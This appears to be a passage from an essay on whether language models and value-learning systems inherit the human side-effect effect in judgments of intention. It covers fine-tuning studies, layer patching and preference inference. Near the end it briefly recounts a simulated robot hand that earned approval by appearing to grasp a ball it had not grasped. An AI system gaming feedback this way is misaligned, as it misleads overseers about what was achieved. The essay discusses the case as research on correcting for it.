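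Developers first pretrain such a model to predict the next word of ordinary text. They then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers, and often on people's ratings of its own answers, so that it works as an assistant.

### Before and after fine-tuning

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) compared pretrained and fine-tuned models from three publicly available families, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They used both versions of each of the 40 scenarios from the brain-scanning study by Ngo and colleagues. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies and doesn't care. They asked each model to rate how intentionally Bill caused the death of babies from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully intentional.

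Each version answered every scenario 283 times. The table shows the average ratings, with model sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Pretrained: harm | Pretrained: help | Gap | Fine-tuned: harm | Fine-tuned: help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
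| Mistral, 7 billion | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

All six fine-tuned models rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones, but most don't closely match the usual human pattern. Fine-tuning raised the ratings for help as well as harm in every model except the largest Gemma. For instance, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama gave helpful side effects an average of 6.55, on the "intentional" side of the scale.

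With 283 answers per scenario, these averages are precise, but all the answers come from one model given one wording. They can't show how much the gap would change with other stories or a different question.

Raimondi and colleagues compare the models with 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios in an earlier study. The people's ratings averaged 7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help, a gap of 3.15. The two larger Gemma models show a wider gap than this, while Llama and Mistral show one about half as wide.

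Twenty-two people are too few to settle this, but Ngo and colleagues collected ratings from a larger group before their brain-scan study. They had 283 people rate longer versions of 30 of the scenarios on a scale from 1 to 8. The gap between harm and help ratings was 1.41 points, equivalent to about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The gaps for Llama and Mistral are close to that, and the gap for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma is three times as large. The human figure may be a little low, because people's ratings for harm and help moved closer together as they read more stories, while the models answered each prompt separately.

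The gap also depends on the story. In *Many Labs 2*, the original chairman stories produced a human gap equivalent to about 5.3 on a 0-to-10 scale. So a gap of 6.07 is large for this set of scenarios, but not far above the human gap for the most famous one.

### Does fine-tuning create the asymmetry?

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the models learn the asymmetry during fine-tuning, because the pretrained versions hardly show it. But the pretrained models may just be bad at answering rating questions. They have learned to continue text, not to follow instructions, and the prompt printed in the paper doesn't indicate which end of the scale means "intentional". A model that mostly ignored the story and produced a plausible number would show almost no gap, whatever it had learned about intention. Its averages would probably fall somewhere in the middle of the scale, as the pretrained models'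 averages do.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, ran into this problem with a newer Gemma model. They had it rate people's motives in short texts, some of which stated a motive outright while others stated its opposite. On a six-point scale, the fine-tuned version rated the two kinds of text 2.3 to 2.7 points apart. The pretrained version rated them only about 0.5 points apart, even with four sample ratings in its prompt. Wu and Shi concluded that comparing the two versions could not show whether fine-tuning had changed how the model judges motives.

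If the pretrained models in the side-effect study also compressed their ratings about fivefold, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's gap of 0.51 would correspond to about 2.5 on the fine-tuned version's scale, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama's 0.24 to about 1.2. That would account for most of the gap after fine-tuning in both models. It would not account for the gap in Mistral, or in the two smallest models, whose gaps started slightly below zero. This is only a rough check because the models and prompts differ, but it shows how much of the apparent change could come from learning to use a rating scale.

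Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may amplify an asymmetry that the pretrained model already has in a hidden form. The evidence supports this weaker claim better than the claim that fine-tuning introduces the asymmetry.

Research on other biases also suggests that they come mainly from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that most biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning changes how they show up. The side-effect effect may not follow the same pattern,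 but their design would be a good way to test it.

Even if fine-tuning creates the asymmetry, we don't know which kind is responsible. It could be supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns to produce answers that people rate highly. If reinforcement learning were the cause, we might suspect that raters reward answers that condemn harm. The side-effect study can't separate the effects of the two methods because it compares only the model before any fine-tuning with the finished model.

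An early study gives some reason to think that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have different effects. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave language models 206 stories from psychology experiments about causes and moral permissibility. They compared a version of GPT-3.5 trained with supervised fine-tuning to one trained with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning version agreed with people less often about what was permissible (20% of stories against 32%) and slightly more often about causes (41% against 38%), although the second difference could easily be due to chance. These models are long out of date, and none of the questions were about intention.

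### What happens when researchers replace a layer?

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a long list of numbers, called activations, changes them and passes them to the next layer, and the last layer produces the model's answer. Raimondi and colleagues found that the activations for harmful and helpful scenarios differed most in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned models, and hardly differed in the pretrained models.

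The researchers then tried to remove the asymmetry with layer patching. They ran a scenario through the pretrained model, copied the activations at one layer, and used them to replace the fine-tuned model's activations at the same layer. The fine-tuned model then finished the calculation. They did this for each layer in turn. Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

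Patching Llama at layer 11 in effect joins the bottom of the pretrained model to the top of the fine-tuned one, because a layer's activations contain the results of all the layers below it. The result shows that the fine-tuned upper layers don't produce the asymmetry by themselves when they receive the pretrained model's activations, but the method can't show that the asymmetry is located in layer 11 alone.

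A gap of zero also doesn't show that the patched model judges intention well, because a model that gave every scenario the same rating would have no gap either. The paper reports the gap after patching but not the average ratings behind it, so we can't tell whether the patched models still distinguished one story from another.

Patching lowered the models' average scores on four general benchmarks by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, but some individual scores changed more. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 53% to 59%. Both new scores are close to those of the pretrained version, 43% and 59%, so patching seems to have undone a good deal of Mistral's fine-tuning along with the asymmetry.

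### Simulated participants in the chairman experiment

Some social scientists use language models in place of human participants, including in Knobe's experiment. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) presented GPT-3.5 with the chairman stories 1,040 times. They analysed its ratings of blame and praise rather than intention. The model gave the harmful chairman the highest possible blame every time, and the helpful chairman the highest possible praise 99% of the time.

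When Park and colleagues listed the answers in the reverse order, GPT-3.5 still gave the highest blame in 94% of runs, but now gave no praise in 96%. In both orders, it usually chose the last option when asked about praise. Testing only one order would have led to the wrong conclusion about how the model judges help. Raimondi and colleagues used a single fixed prompt, so their study has no similar check.

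*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reran 12 classic studies with simulated participants, including both of Knobe's 2003 experiments, about the chairman and the lieutenant. For Knobe's experiments, it used as many simulated participants as he had real ones. Some had no stated identity, some had an age and occupation, and others had a whole life story.

The main score estimates the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. In its simplest form, it is:

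agreement = P(human effect) × P(simulated effect) + P(no human effect) × P(no simulated effect)

Each P is the probability of that conclusion given the data, starting from even odds. Knobe's data make the human effect almost certain, so the score is close to the probability that the simulated participants show it too. The full version also gives a score near zero if the simulated effect is in the opposite direction.

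In a test of how well language models reproduce human behaviour, four models averaged .968 on Knobe's study. The same models scored .352 on an experiment about trusting strangers with money, and the average for single models across all 12 studies was .397. The models therefore reproduced the side-effect effect much more reliably than most of the human behaviour in the 12 studies.

Knobe's paper is famous, so the models' training data may have included discussions of it. Liu and colleagues reworded the stories, which lowered the score only to .924, and replaced names with general descriptions, which lowered it to .916. They also asked two models to identify the study. DeepSeek V3.2 did so every time and GPT OSS 120b only 5% of the time, yet both scored above .99. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need to recognise the study to give the usual answers. But a model could still have learned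 how people answer such stories without learning who wrote them. The 80 less famous scenarios are more reassuring on this point.

The score is a poor measure of the effect's size. Under the formula that Liu and colleagues use for yes-or-no answers, a gap of 40 percentage points in an experiment as large as the chairman one would score about .98, and a gap of 100 points could hardly score higher. HumanStudy-Bench is therefore evidence that these models show the asymmetry, but not that they show more of it than people do.

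### Newer models and the question of motive

The models in HumanStudy-Bench are a generation or more behind the best current ones. Wu and Shi tested much newer models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but they asked about motives rather than side effects. In their story, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. The models rated possible motives from 1 to 6, and Wu and Shi compared the ratings with those of 867 people.

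When Bauer reported the fraud, all four Claude models gave him higher ratings than people did for concern to help others (by 0.59 to 1.59 points) and lower ratings for eagerness to harm or humiliate others (by 0.08 to 1.71 points). The models therefore interpreted the same behaviour more charitably than people did. This doesn't make them wrong, because the story never says what Bauer's motives were.

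A model could show both this charity and an exaggerated side-effect effect, because it could call a harm intentional without saying that the agent wanted it. Bauer is also doing something most people approve of, so we can't infer from his case how these models would describe the motives of someone who knowingly does harm.

### What would a value-learning system record?

Suppose a developer asks a language model what people did intentionally and treats the answers as a record of what those people wanted. Every agent in the 80 scenarios is indifferent to the side effect, but if the developer used the fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the record would show strong desires for the harmful side effects and weak ones for the helpful ones. Bill, for example, would appear to want babies to die. The record could contain the human asymmetry, or a larger one, even if no person had judged any of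 these cases.

But the same model might correctly answer that Bill was trying to make his deadline, as the story says. Raimondi and colleagues didn't ask about goals, and HumanStudy-Bench repeats Knobe's questions, which weren't about goals either. These results show how models use the word "intentionally", but not what the models could infer about someone's aims if a developer asked directly.

A language model's answers can depend heavily on the form of the question. Wu and Shi found that an open Gemma model rated duty higher than people did for a whistleblower who went to the authorities. But when it completed a sentence about why a similar whistleblower had acted, it mentioned duty only 35% of the time, compared with more than 70% for people. It mentioned a wish to harm colleagues in at least 55% of its answers when the story included a grudge, and almost never otherwise.

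They also compared the Gemma model's ratings with its activations, using a simple detector they had trained to recognise each motive. For self-interest and the wish to harm, the two measures roughly agreed. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the activations suggested. A model's description of a person can therefore differ from how it represents him internally, at least as far as such a detector can measure. The same method could help show whether a fine-tuned model represents the two men in the chairman stories differently or only describes them differently.

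## Is human goal attribution too value-laden to be a neutral first stage of value learning?

Suppose a developer plans to find out what people want before deciding which wants to promote. The research on side effects suggests an argument that this plan fails at its first step:

1. The first stage must report what people want without judging whether it is good.
2. To do so, it copies the human theory of mind or learns from people's reports about one another.
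3. Those reports change with moral valence, even when the agent's attitude stays the same.
4. So the first stage is not neutral.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A system can learn from a biased source without inheriting the bias if it knows about the bias and can adjust for it. The argument also assumes that the reports aren't corrected before they are used as a record of what someone wants.

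### Which premises hold up?

The first premise is a requirement that designers set themselves, so evidence can't refute it, although someone might think it a bad requirement.

The second premise is true of some proposals. De Font-Reaulx recommends Bayesian models of theory of mind for value learning, and Varshney suggests that language models could identify the agents in a story and judge how intentional they are. But theory of mind includes several abilities. A designer could copy the ability to infer which goals would make an action sensible, as inverse planning does, without copying the ability to judge whether the result was intentional.

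How well the evidence supports the third premise depends on which word people are asked about. On seven-point scales, the gap between harm and help was 3.2 points for "intentionally" in *Many Labs 2*. Pettit and Knobe report smaller gaps for other words. Average agreement that the chairman "decided" to cause the side effect was 4.6 for harm and 2.7 for help, and in a study by Tannenbaum, Ditto and Pizarro, average ratings of his "desire" to cause it were 3.4 and 1.6. Fiery Cushman wrote 21 stories about side effects, each with a good and a bad version, and for every story, people agreed more that the agent "intended" the bad side effect than the good one.

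The average for the chairman's desire to harm is below the middle of the scale, so most people probably didn't think he wanted the harm. They were less sure of this than they were that the other chairman didn't want to help. Pettit and Knobe argue that the gap between the averages matters more than which side of the midpoint an answer falls on. That is reasonable for their purpose, since they want to find out whether morality affects how people use these words. Whether the gap matters for a value-learning system depends on how the system stores the answers. If it recorded a desire only when the average was above the midpoint, the two chairmen would get the same entry, but if it stored the averages, the first would seem to want harm more than the second wants to help.

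Pettit and Knobe also point out that moral valence makes little difference when someone wants an outcome, acts to get it and succeeds as planned. The third premise is therefore mainly about side effects, but that still covers many cases, because nearly everything people do has side effects.

Participants in these studies were not asked what the chairman was trying to achieve, and readers asked to predict his next decision did not expect him to pay for more harm. So the third premise is well supported for "intentionally" and "intended", has some support for "desire", and is largely untested for goals.

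### Four ways for moral valence to get in

Moral judgment can enter value learning most directly through labels. If a developer asks people what an agent did intentionally and trains a system to predict the answers, the system will learn the side-effect effect. Using a language model to label the examples wouldn't avoid this, since fine-tuned models show the asymmetry too. The labels also depend heavily on wording, so a developer who treated "intentionally", "intended" and "intention" as interchangeable would get different labels for the same act. Pettit and Knobe describe a study by Hugh McCann in which 64% of people said that the chairman "intentionally" harmed the environment, 42% said that he "intended" to harm it, and 27% said that harming it was his "intention".

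Moral valence can also enter through the prior, if the system bases it on what human observers expect. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, show that observers' expectations can differ from people's actual preferences. Participants repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing payoffs with a stranger, and predicted other people's choices. Choosers gave their own payoff about nine times as much weight as the stranger's, and predictors rightly expected self-interest to dominate. But choosers disliked being ahead of the stranger more than being behind, and predictors started out expecting the opposite. A system that copied the predictors' prior would start with the same mistake. This mistake is about inequality, but observers could also be wrong about harmful side effects.

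Moral judgment can also enter through the list of goals a system considers, since the system can only explain behaviour by goals on that list. Stanley and colleagues warn that a model with no separate term for altruism will treat concern for others as a dislike of inequality. Moral valence could affect which goals each person's list includes. Someone listing what a driver might want could easily include "to pollute", because people argue about pollution, but would hardly think of "to wear down the tyres". Both are side effects of driving, but only the first could then be recorded as a desire.

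Finally, moral valence can enter when researchers decide whether a model works. They often count it as a success when a model's inferences match those of human observers. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, for example, reports that inverse planning models can closely match how observers infer beliefs, preferences and costs. This test suits a model of observers, but not a model of the people they observe if the observers are wrong. A system that inferred that neither chairman wanted to affect the environment would match what both men said. But if it were scored on agreement with readers' answers about "intentionally", it would disagree with about four in five readers of the harm story, and its developer might change it to show the asymmetry and consider that an improvement.

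### Does a driver want to pollute?

Suppose Nora drives to work, knowing that her car pollutes the air. Her neighbour Tom cycles to save money, knowing that this keeps the air cleaner. Neither cares about the air. A system collects observers' judgments of what each does intentionally and treats them as a list of what each wants. If people judge Nora and Tom as they judge the chairmen, the system will record that Nora wants pollution and that Tom has no particular wish for clean air. When Nora later asks it to choose between two equally fast cars, it may pick the more polluting one to satisfy that supposed want.

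Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and the asymmetry might be weaker for Nora than for the chairman, because driving to work is normal and people may not expect her to feel strongly about it. But the system would make the same mistake with any side effect that observers call intentional, by treating "she knew about it and went ahead" as "she wanted it".

A system that learns only from Nora's choices gets no data containing the word "intentionally". Suppose that driving takes her 20 minutes and produces 4 units of pollution, while the bus takes 50 minutes and produces 1 unit. The system assumes that she dislikes every minute of travel equally, and uses her choice to infer how she feels about pollution. She drives, which saves 30 minutes and causes 3 more units, so she wouldn't spend ten minutes per unit to avoid pollution. She may like pollution, be indifferent to it, or dislike it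 a little.

More choices can narrow this down:

| Nora's choice | What it shows about one unit of pollution |
|---|---|
| She drives (20 minutes, 4 units) instead of taking the bus (50 minutes, 1 unit) | She would not spend 10 minutes to avoid it |
| She regularly borrows an electric car (20 minutes, 1 unit) when one is free | She does not like it |
| She goes back to her own car when the electric one takes 25 minutes | She would not spend 1.7 minutes to avoid it |

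The system can now conclude that Nora doesn't want pollution and won't go far out of her way to prevent it. The calculation would be the same if the side effect were helpful instead of harmful.

However, learning from choices doesn't guarantee the right answer. Suppose the system starts by assigning equal probability to every value from −20 to +20 minutes that Nora might place on a unit of pollution. After observing her drive once, it rules out everything below −10. The average of what remains is +5, so its best guess is that she likes pollution. It will correct this when she borrows the electric car, but until then it needs a better prior, such as the assumption that hardly anyone likes pollution for its own sake, which it can't get from watching Nora drive.

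It also helps if the system represents why Nora values things. De Font-Reaulx describes Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A system that learns from her behaviour may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she values it only as a way to avoid flu. He proposes that the value of an outcome is the value it has for its own sake plus the value of what it helps to bring about. For Nora, pollution has no value of the second kind, because she would still get to work on time if a perfect filter removed it from her exhaust. The test from Ward and colleagues gives the same answer. The bus would be no more attractive to her if it were certain to pollute as much as her car, so she did not intend the pollution. But if the bus were certain to take only 20 minutes, she might as well take it, so she did intend the short journey.

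### When is the asymmetry good evidence?

The third premise also says that the agent's attitude stays the same. Uttich and Lombrozo would dispute this, because they think the harmful decision gives readers more information about the chairman. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey that draws on social science for AI researchers, presents the side-effect effect this way.

But a system that has already seen the agent's choice may not need this information a second time. Suppose it watches Nora drive, updates its beliefs about her, and then asks ten neighbours what she wants. If the neighbours know only that she drives, treating their opinions as ten new pieces of evidence would count the same observation eleven times. The neighbours can add something only if they know more about Nora, or about what drivers are usually like, than the system does.

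A developer can learn more from observers by asking separately what the agent was trying to achieve, what she knew would happen, and how she felt about it. The "knowingly" studies suggest that this would help, since people rarely called the harm intentional when they could choose a better description. The question about feelings may be the most useful, because *Intensity of Caring About an Action's Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor's Intentions* found that people's judgments of intention depend partly on how much they think the agent cares about the side effect.

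Asking separately whether someone knew about an outcome and whether she wanted it would prevent a "yes" that means "she knew" from being recorded as "she wanted it". Some effect of moral valence would remain, because ratings of the chairman's desire also differ between the two stories.

### Behaviour alone is not enough

A developer who ignores observers and learns only from choices, using as few assumptions as possible, still has to assume something about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which assigns a value to each thing she might do in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes her habits, biases and mistakes. The developer sees only her behaviour and has to work out both components from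 it.

The trouble is that any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. Here are four explanations of everything Nora does:

| What Nora values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Short journeys and, slightly, clean air | She picks the option she values most |
| Long journeys and, slightly, dirty air | She picks the option she values least |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed rule for each situation, whatever she values |
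| Doing exactly what she does in each situation | She picks the option she values most |

All four predict that she will drive rather than take the bus, and that she will borrow the electric car when it is just as fast. Watching her for another ten years would not distinguish them, because they make the same prediction in every situation she could face. The earlier conclusion that she does not want pollution relied on the assumption that she usually picks what she prefers.

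A preference for simple explanations would not rule out the second explanation, even though it sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, the second explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses her values and how she uses them. The third and fourth are among the simplest that fit, since they need little more than a description of her behaviour.

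A realistic explanation would probably be longer. People are neither perfectly rational nor perfectly perverse, so it would have to describe their biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim about length but don't prove it. The results about simplicity also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest.

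If a system has no idea which reward function is right, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible loss.

The problem can also arise when people act sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even better, and she stays in the game. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. Staying in makes sense either way, so we can't tell from that choice whether she wants to win or lose. We could find out by looking at how she reached her decision, if we knew how to interpret what goes on in her head. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but to learn her goal from that, we would have to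 assume that she is then trying to get what she wants.

So a first stage with no assumptions is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions "normative" because they concern which values are likely and what counts as rational. But an assumption can be normative in this sense without involving moral approval. For example, we can rule out the second explanation of Nora's behavior by assuming that people usually pick the faster of two otherwise identical journeys because they prefer it. Somebody who hates cars can accept this assumption as easily as somebody who loves them. The proof therefore doesn't undermine the first premise of the argument, which requires a record that doesn't depend on moral approval, because such a record can still rest on many assumptions.

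### Borrowing the assumptions from people

People constantly judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong has proposed giving some of these assumptions to AI systems. In *Humans interpreting humans*, he suggests the rule that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about the other. Most of us agree, for instance, that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans, and that a friend who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. He thinks we agree because evolution gave us similar machinery for judging each other, and because we use much of it to judge ourselves.

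The assumptions might not need to be very complicated. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that a procedure for extracting preferences could be much simpler than the preferences themselves, since it would only have to work on humans. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a system that understood human concepts well enough might be able to find the extra information in a collection of existing psychology research.

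Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss the side-effect effect, but it matters for this proposal because agreement isn't a good sign of accuracy when everyone has the same bias. About nine in ten Germans said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, which tells us very little about whether he wanted to. The rule in *Humans interpreting humans* is only that people's models are informative, so it can still hold, just as a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is still informative. But a developer who uses the rule needs to know when people's judgments are off and by how much.

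The other is that the proposal works best when people's views of someone match his view of himself. These differ in the chairman's case, since observers attribute more desire to him in the harm story than in the help story, whatever he says. A system that relied on both would have to decide whom to believe. It might give the agent's own account more weight when observers are likely to disapprove, but those are also the cases where he has most reason to lie. Self-reports are slanted too. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, people rated their own true selves 82.8 on average for being good and 15.0 for being bad, compared with 71.8 and 27.2 for other people's true selves.

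The shared assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They conclude that a description of someone's preferences and biases also carries information about the writer's culture. The reversed side-effect effect in Samoa and Vanuatu fits this conclusion. A system that learned from observers there might describe the chairman differently from one that learned from observers in Germany.

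Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, goes further and argues that what someone prefers is "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that we choose for some purpose. Other people's preferences seem like facts only because we all interpret each other in much the same way. If Armstrong is right, it is harder to say that observers misjudge the chairman, because there may be no fact about what he wanted.

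Some interpretations would still serve the purpose better than others. If the purpose is to give people what they want, an interpretation that makes a system choose the dirtier car for Nora is a bad one, as she could tell the system herself.

### Would a value-laden reading be better?

Some people would reject the first premise and say that a system should learn to see side effects as people do. People value holding each other responsible for the harm they knowingly cause, and a system that learned only what people were aiming at would miss this.

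The law gives some support to this view. Ashton explains that oblique intent exists because defendants shouldn't be able to excuse a result just by saying it wasn't their purpose. He also expects algorithms to do more damage through side effects than by aiming at harm, because a system that focuses on one result and lacks common sense may follow policies that any human would find unforgivably careless. But purpose still matters in law. If a father throws his child out of a burning house to save its life, knowing the fall will injure it badly, one proposed definition of oblique intent would not count the injury as intended, because his purpose was to protect the child from serious harm.

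*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a broader doubt about a record that contains only preferences. It argues that preferences don't adequately represent human values, partly because some values can't be compared on a single scale. And Varshney deliberately builds the valence-dependent inference of intention into his model, because he wants AI systems to compute moral judgments the way people do.

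These are good reasons for a system to know how people assign responsibility, but not for it to record what an agent is held responsible for as something the agent wants. If Nora's neighbours blame her for the dirty air, that is a fact about the neighbours. If she feels guilty about it, her guilt suggests that she dislikes pollution. A system can record both the blame and the guilt without recording that she wants to pollute. Varshney's model would be useful for predicting how people will react when an AI system causes harm, which is one of the uses he has in mind, but it would be a poor guide to what the system's users want.

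One could still try to use judgments of intention as evidence of what the *observers* value. Will Gervais and colleagues did this in 2025 with a story about an editor who publishes an article to sell newspapers. He knows the article will change how many people believe in God, but he doesn't care. Participants were slightly more likely to say he intended the effect when the article reduced belief than when it increased belief. Gervais and colleagues concluded that people have an intuitive preference for religious belief.

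Quillien (2025), in *Intention judgments are not a reliable measure of intuitive preferences*, replies that this reasoning would lead to absurd conclusions in other cases. In one study, a character stops a nuclear explosion by luckily guessing a ten-digit code, and people say he did it intentionally. When the same kind of guess wins someone a lottery, they say he did not win intentionally. By this reasoning, people would prefer nuclear explosions to lottery wins. Judgments of intention can therefore mislead a system about the observers as well as the agent, and the system would do better to ask each of them directly what they value.

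### What could a designer check?

A simple check is to give the system matched pairs of stories that differ only in whether the side effect is harmful or helpful, and compare the desires it attributes to the agent. The test should also include stories in which the agent does want the side effect, because a system that always answered "no desire" would also show no difference between the matched stories. Adding a third version with a neutral side effect, such as a product turning yellow, would show whether the system exaggerates the desire for harm, understates the desire to help, or both.

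A developer can use the same stories to test the human labels. If answers vary as much as they did in *Many Labs 2*, the developer would need about 200 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between the versions on a seven-point scale.

Another check is to change the observers instead of the story. Suppose an agent's plan will lead more people to stop eating meat, and he doesn't care whether it does. A developer could train one copy of the system on labels from people who think this result is good and another on labels from people who think it is bad. If the two copies attribute different goals to the agent, those attributions depend on the labelers' moral views.

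When a study uses a story, nobody can check what the fictional chairman wanted. Experiments by Stanley and colleagues suggest a way around this, although they were not designed to study side effects. In one, participants predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the researchers had fixed in advance. A developer could add a side effect to each choice, such as a gain or loss for a charity, and program the agents to ignore it. People would watch the agents choose and then report what the agents wanted. Since the agents would give the charity no weight, the developer would know exactly how wrong each report was.

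This design could also separate sound inference from distortion. Researchers could use a Bayesian model to calculate how much an ideal observer would learn from the same choices. If people's reports differed between harm and help by no more than the model's estimates did, people would be making good use of the evidence. Any further difference would be a bias that the developer should correct.

One way to correct it is to model the observers explicitly. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) develop a theory for a related problem, in which people reward an AI system for something it hasn't done. In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators watching on video thought it had grasped it and approved. An ordinary system would learn that people like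 to see a hand in front of a ball. Lang and Forré propose crediting the approval to the successful grasp the evaluators believed they saw. In their model, each feature a person cares about contributes to her feedback the degree to which she believes it is present, multiplied by how much she likes it, and her feedback is the sum of these contributions. Given her beliefs, a system can infer what she likes from her feedback.

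Applying this idea to the side-effect effect is an extrapolation. Suppose Knobe is right that observers report how far an agent's attitude is from the default. In the example with invented numbers, the default was −0.8 for harm and +0.8 for help, so observers would report +0.8 for the indifferent chairman in the harm case and −0.8 for the one in the help case. A system that knew the defaults could add them back and get 0 for both. But if a wish to blame produced the asymmetry instead, this correction could replace one error with another.

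The developer would also need the right mix of examples. Lang and Forré show that feedback can leave a person's values ambiguous unless her beliefs about what she observes are varied enough. A similar problem would arise here if every agent in the training data were indifferent to the harm, as in nearly all the classic stories. The system could learn that observers' reports of intention are higher for harm, but not how much they should rise when an agent wants the harm. To learn that, it would need examples of agents who regret the harm and agents who enjoy it, with their attitudes established independently of the observers' opinions.
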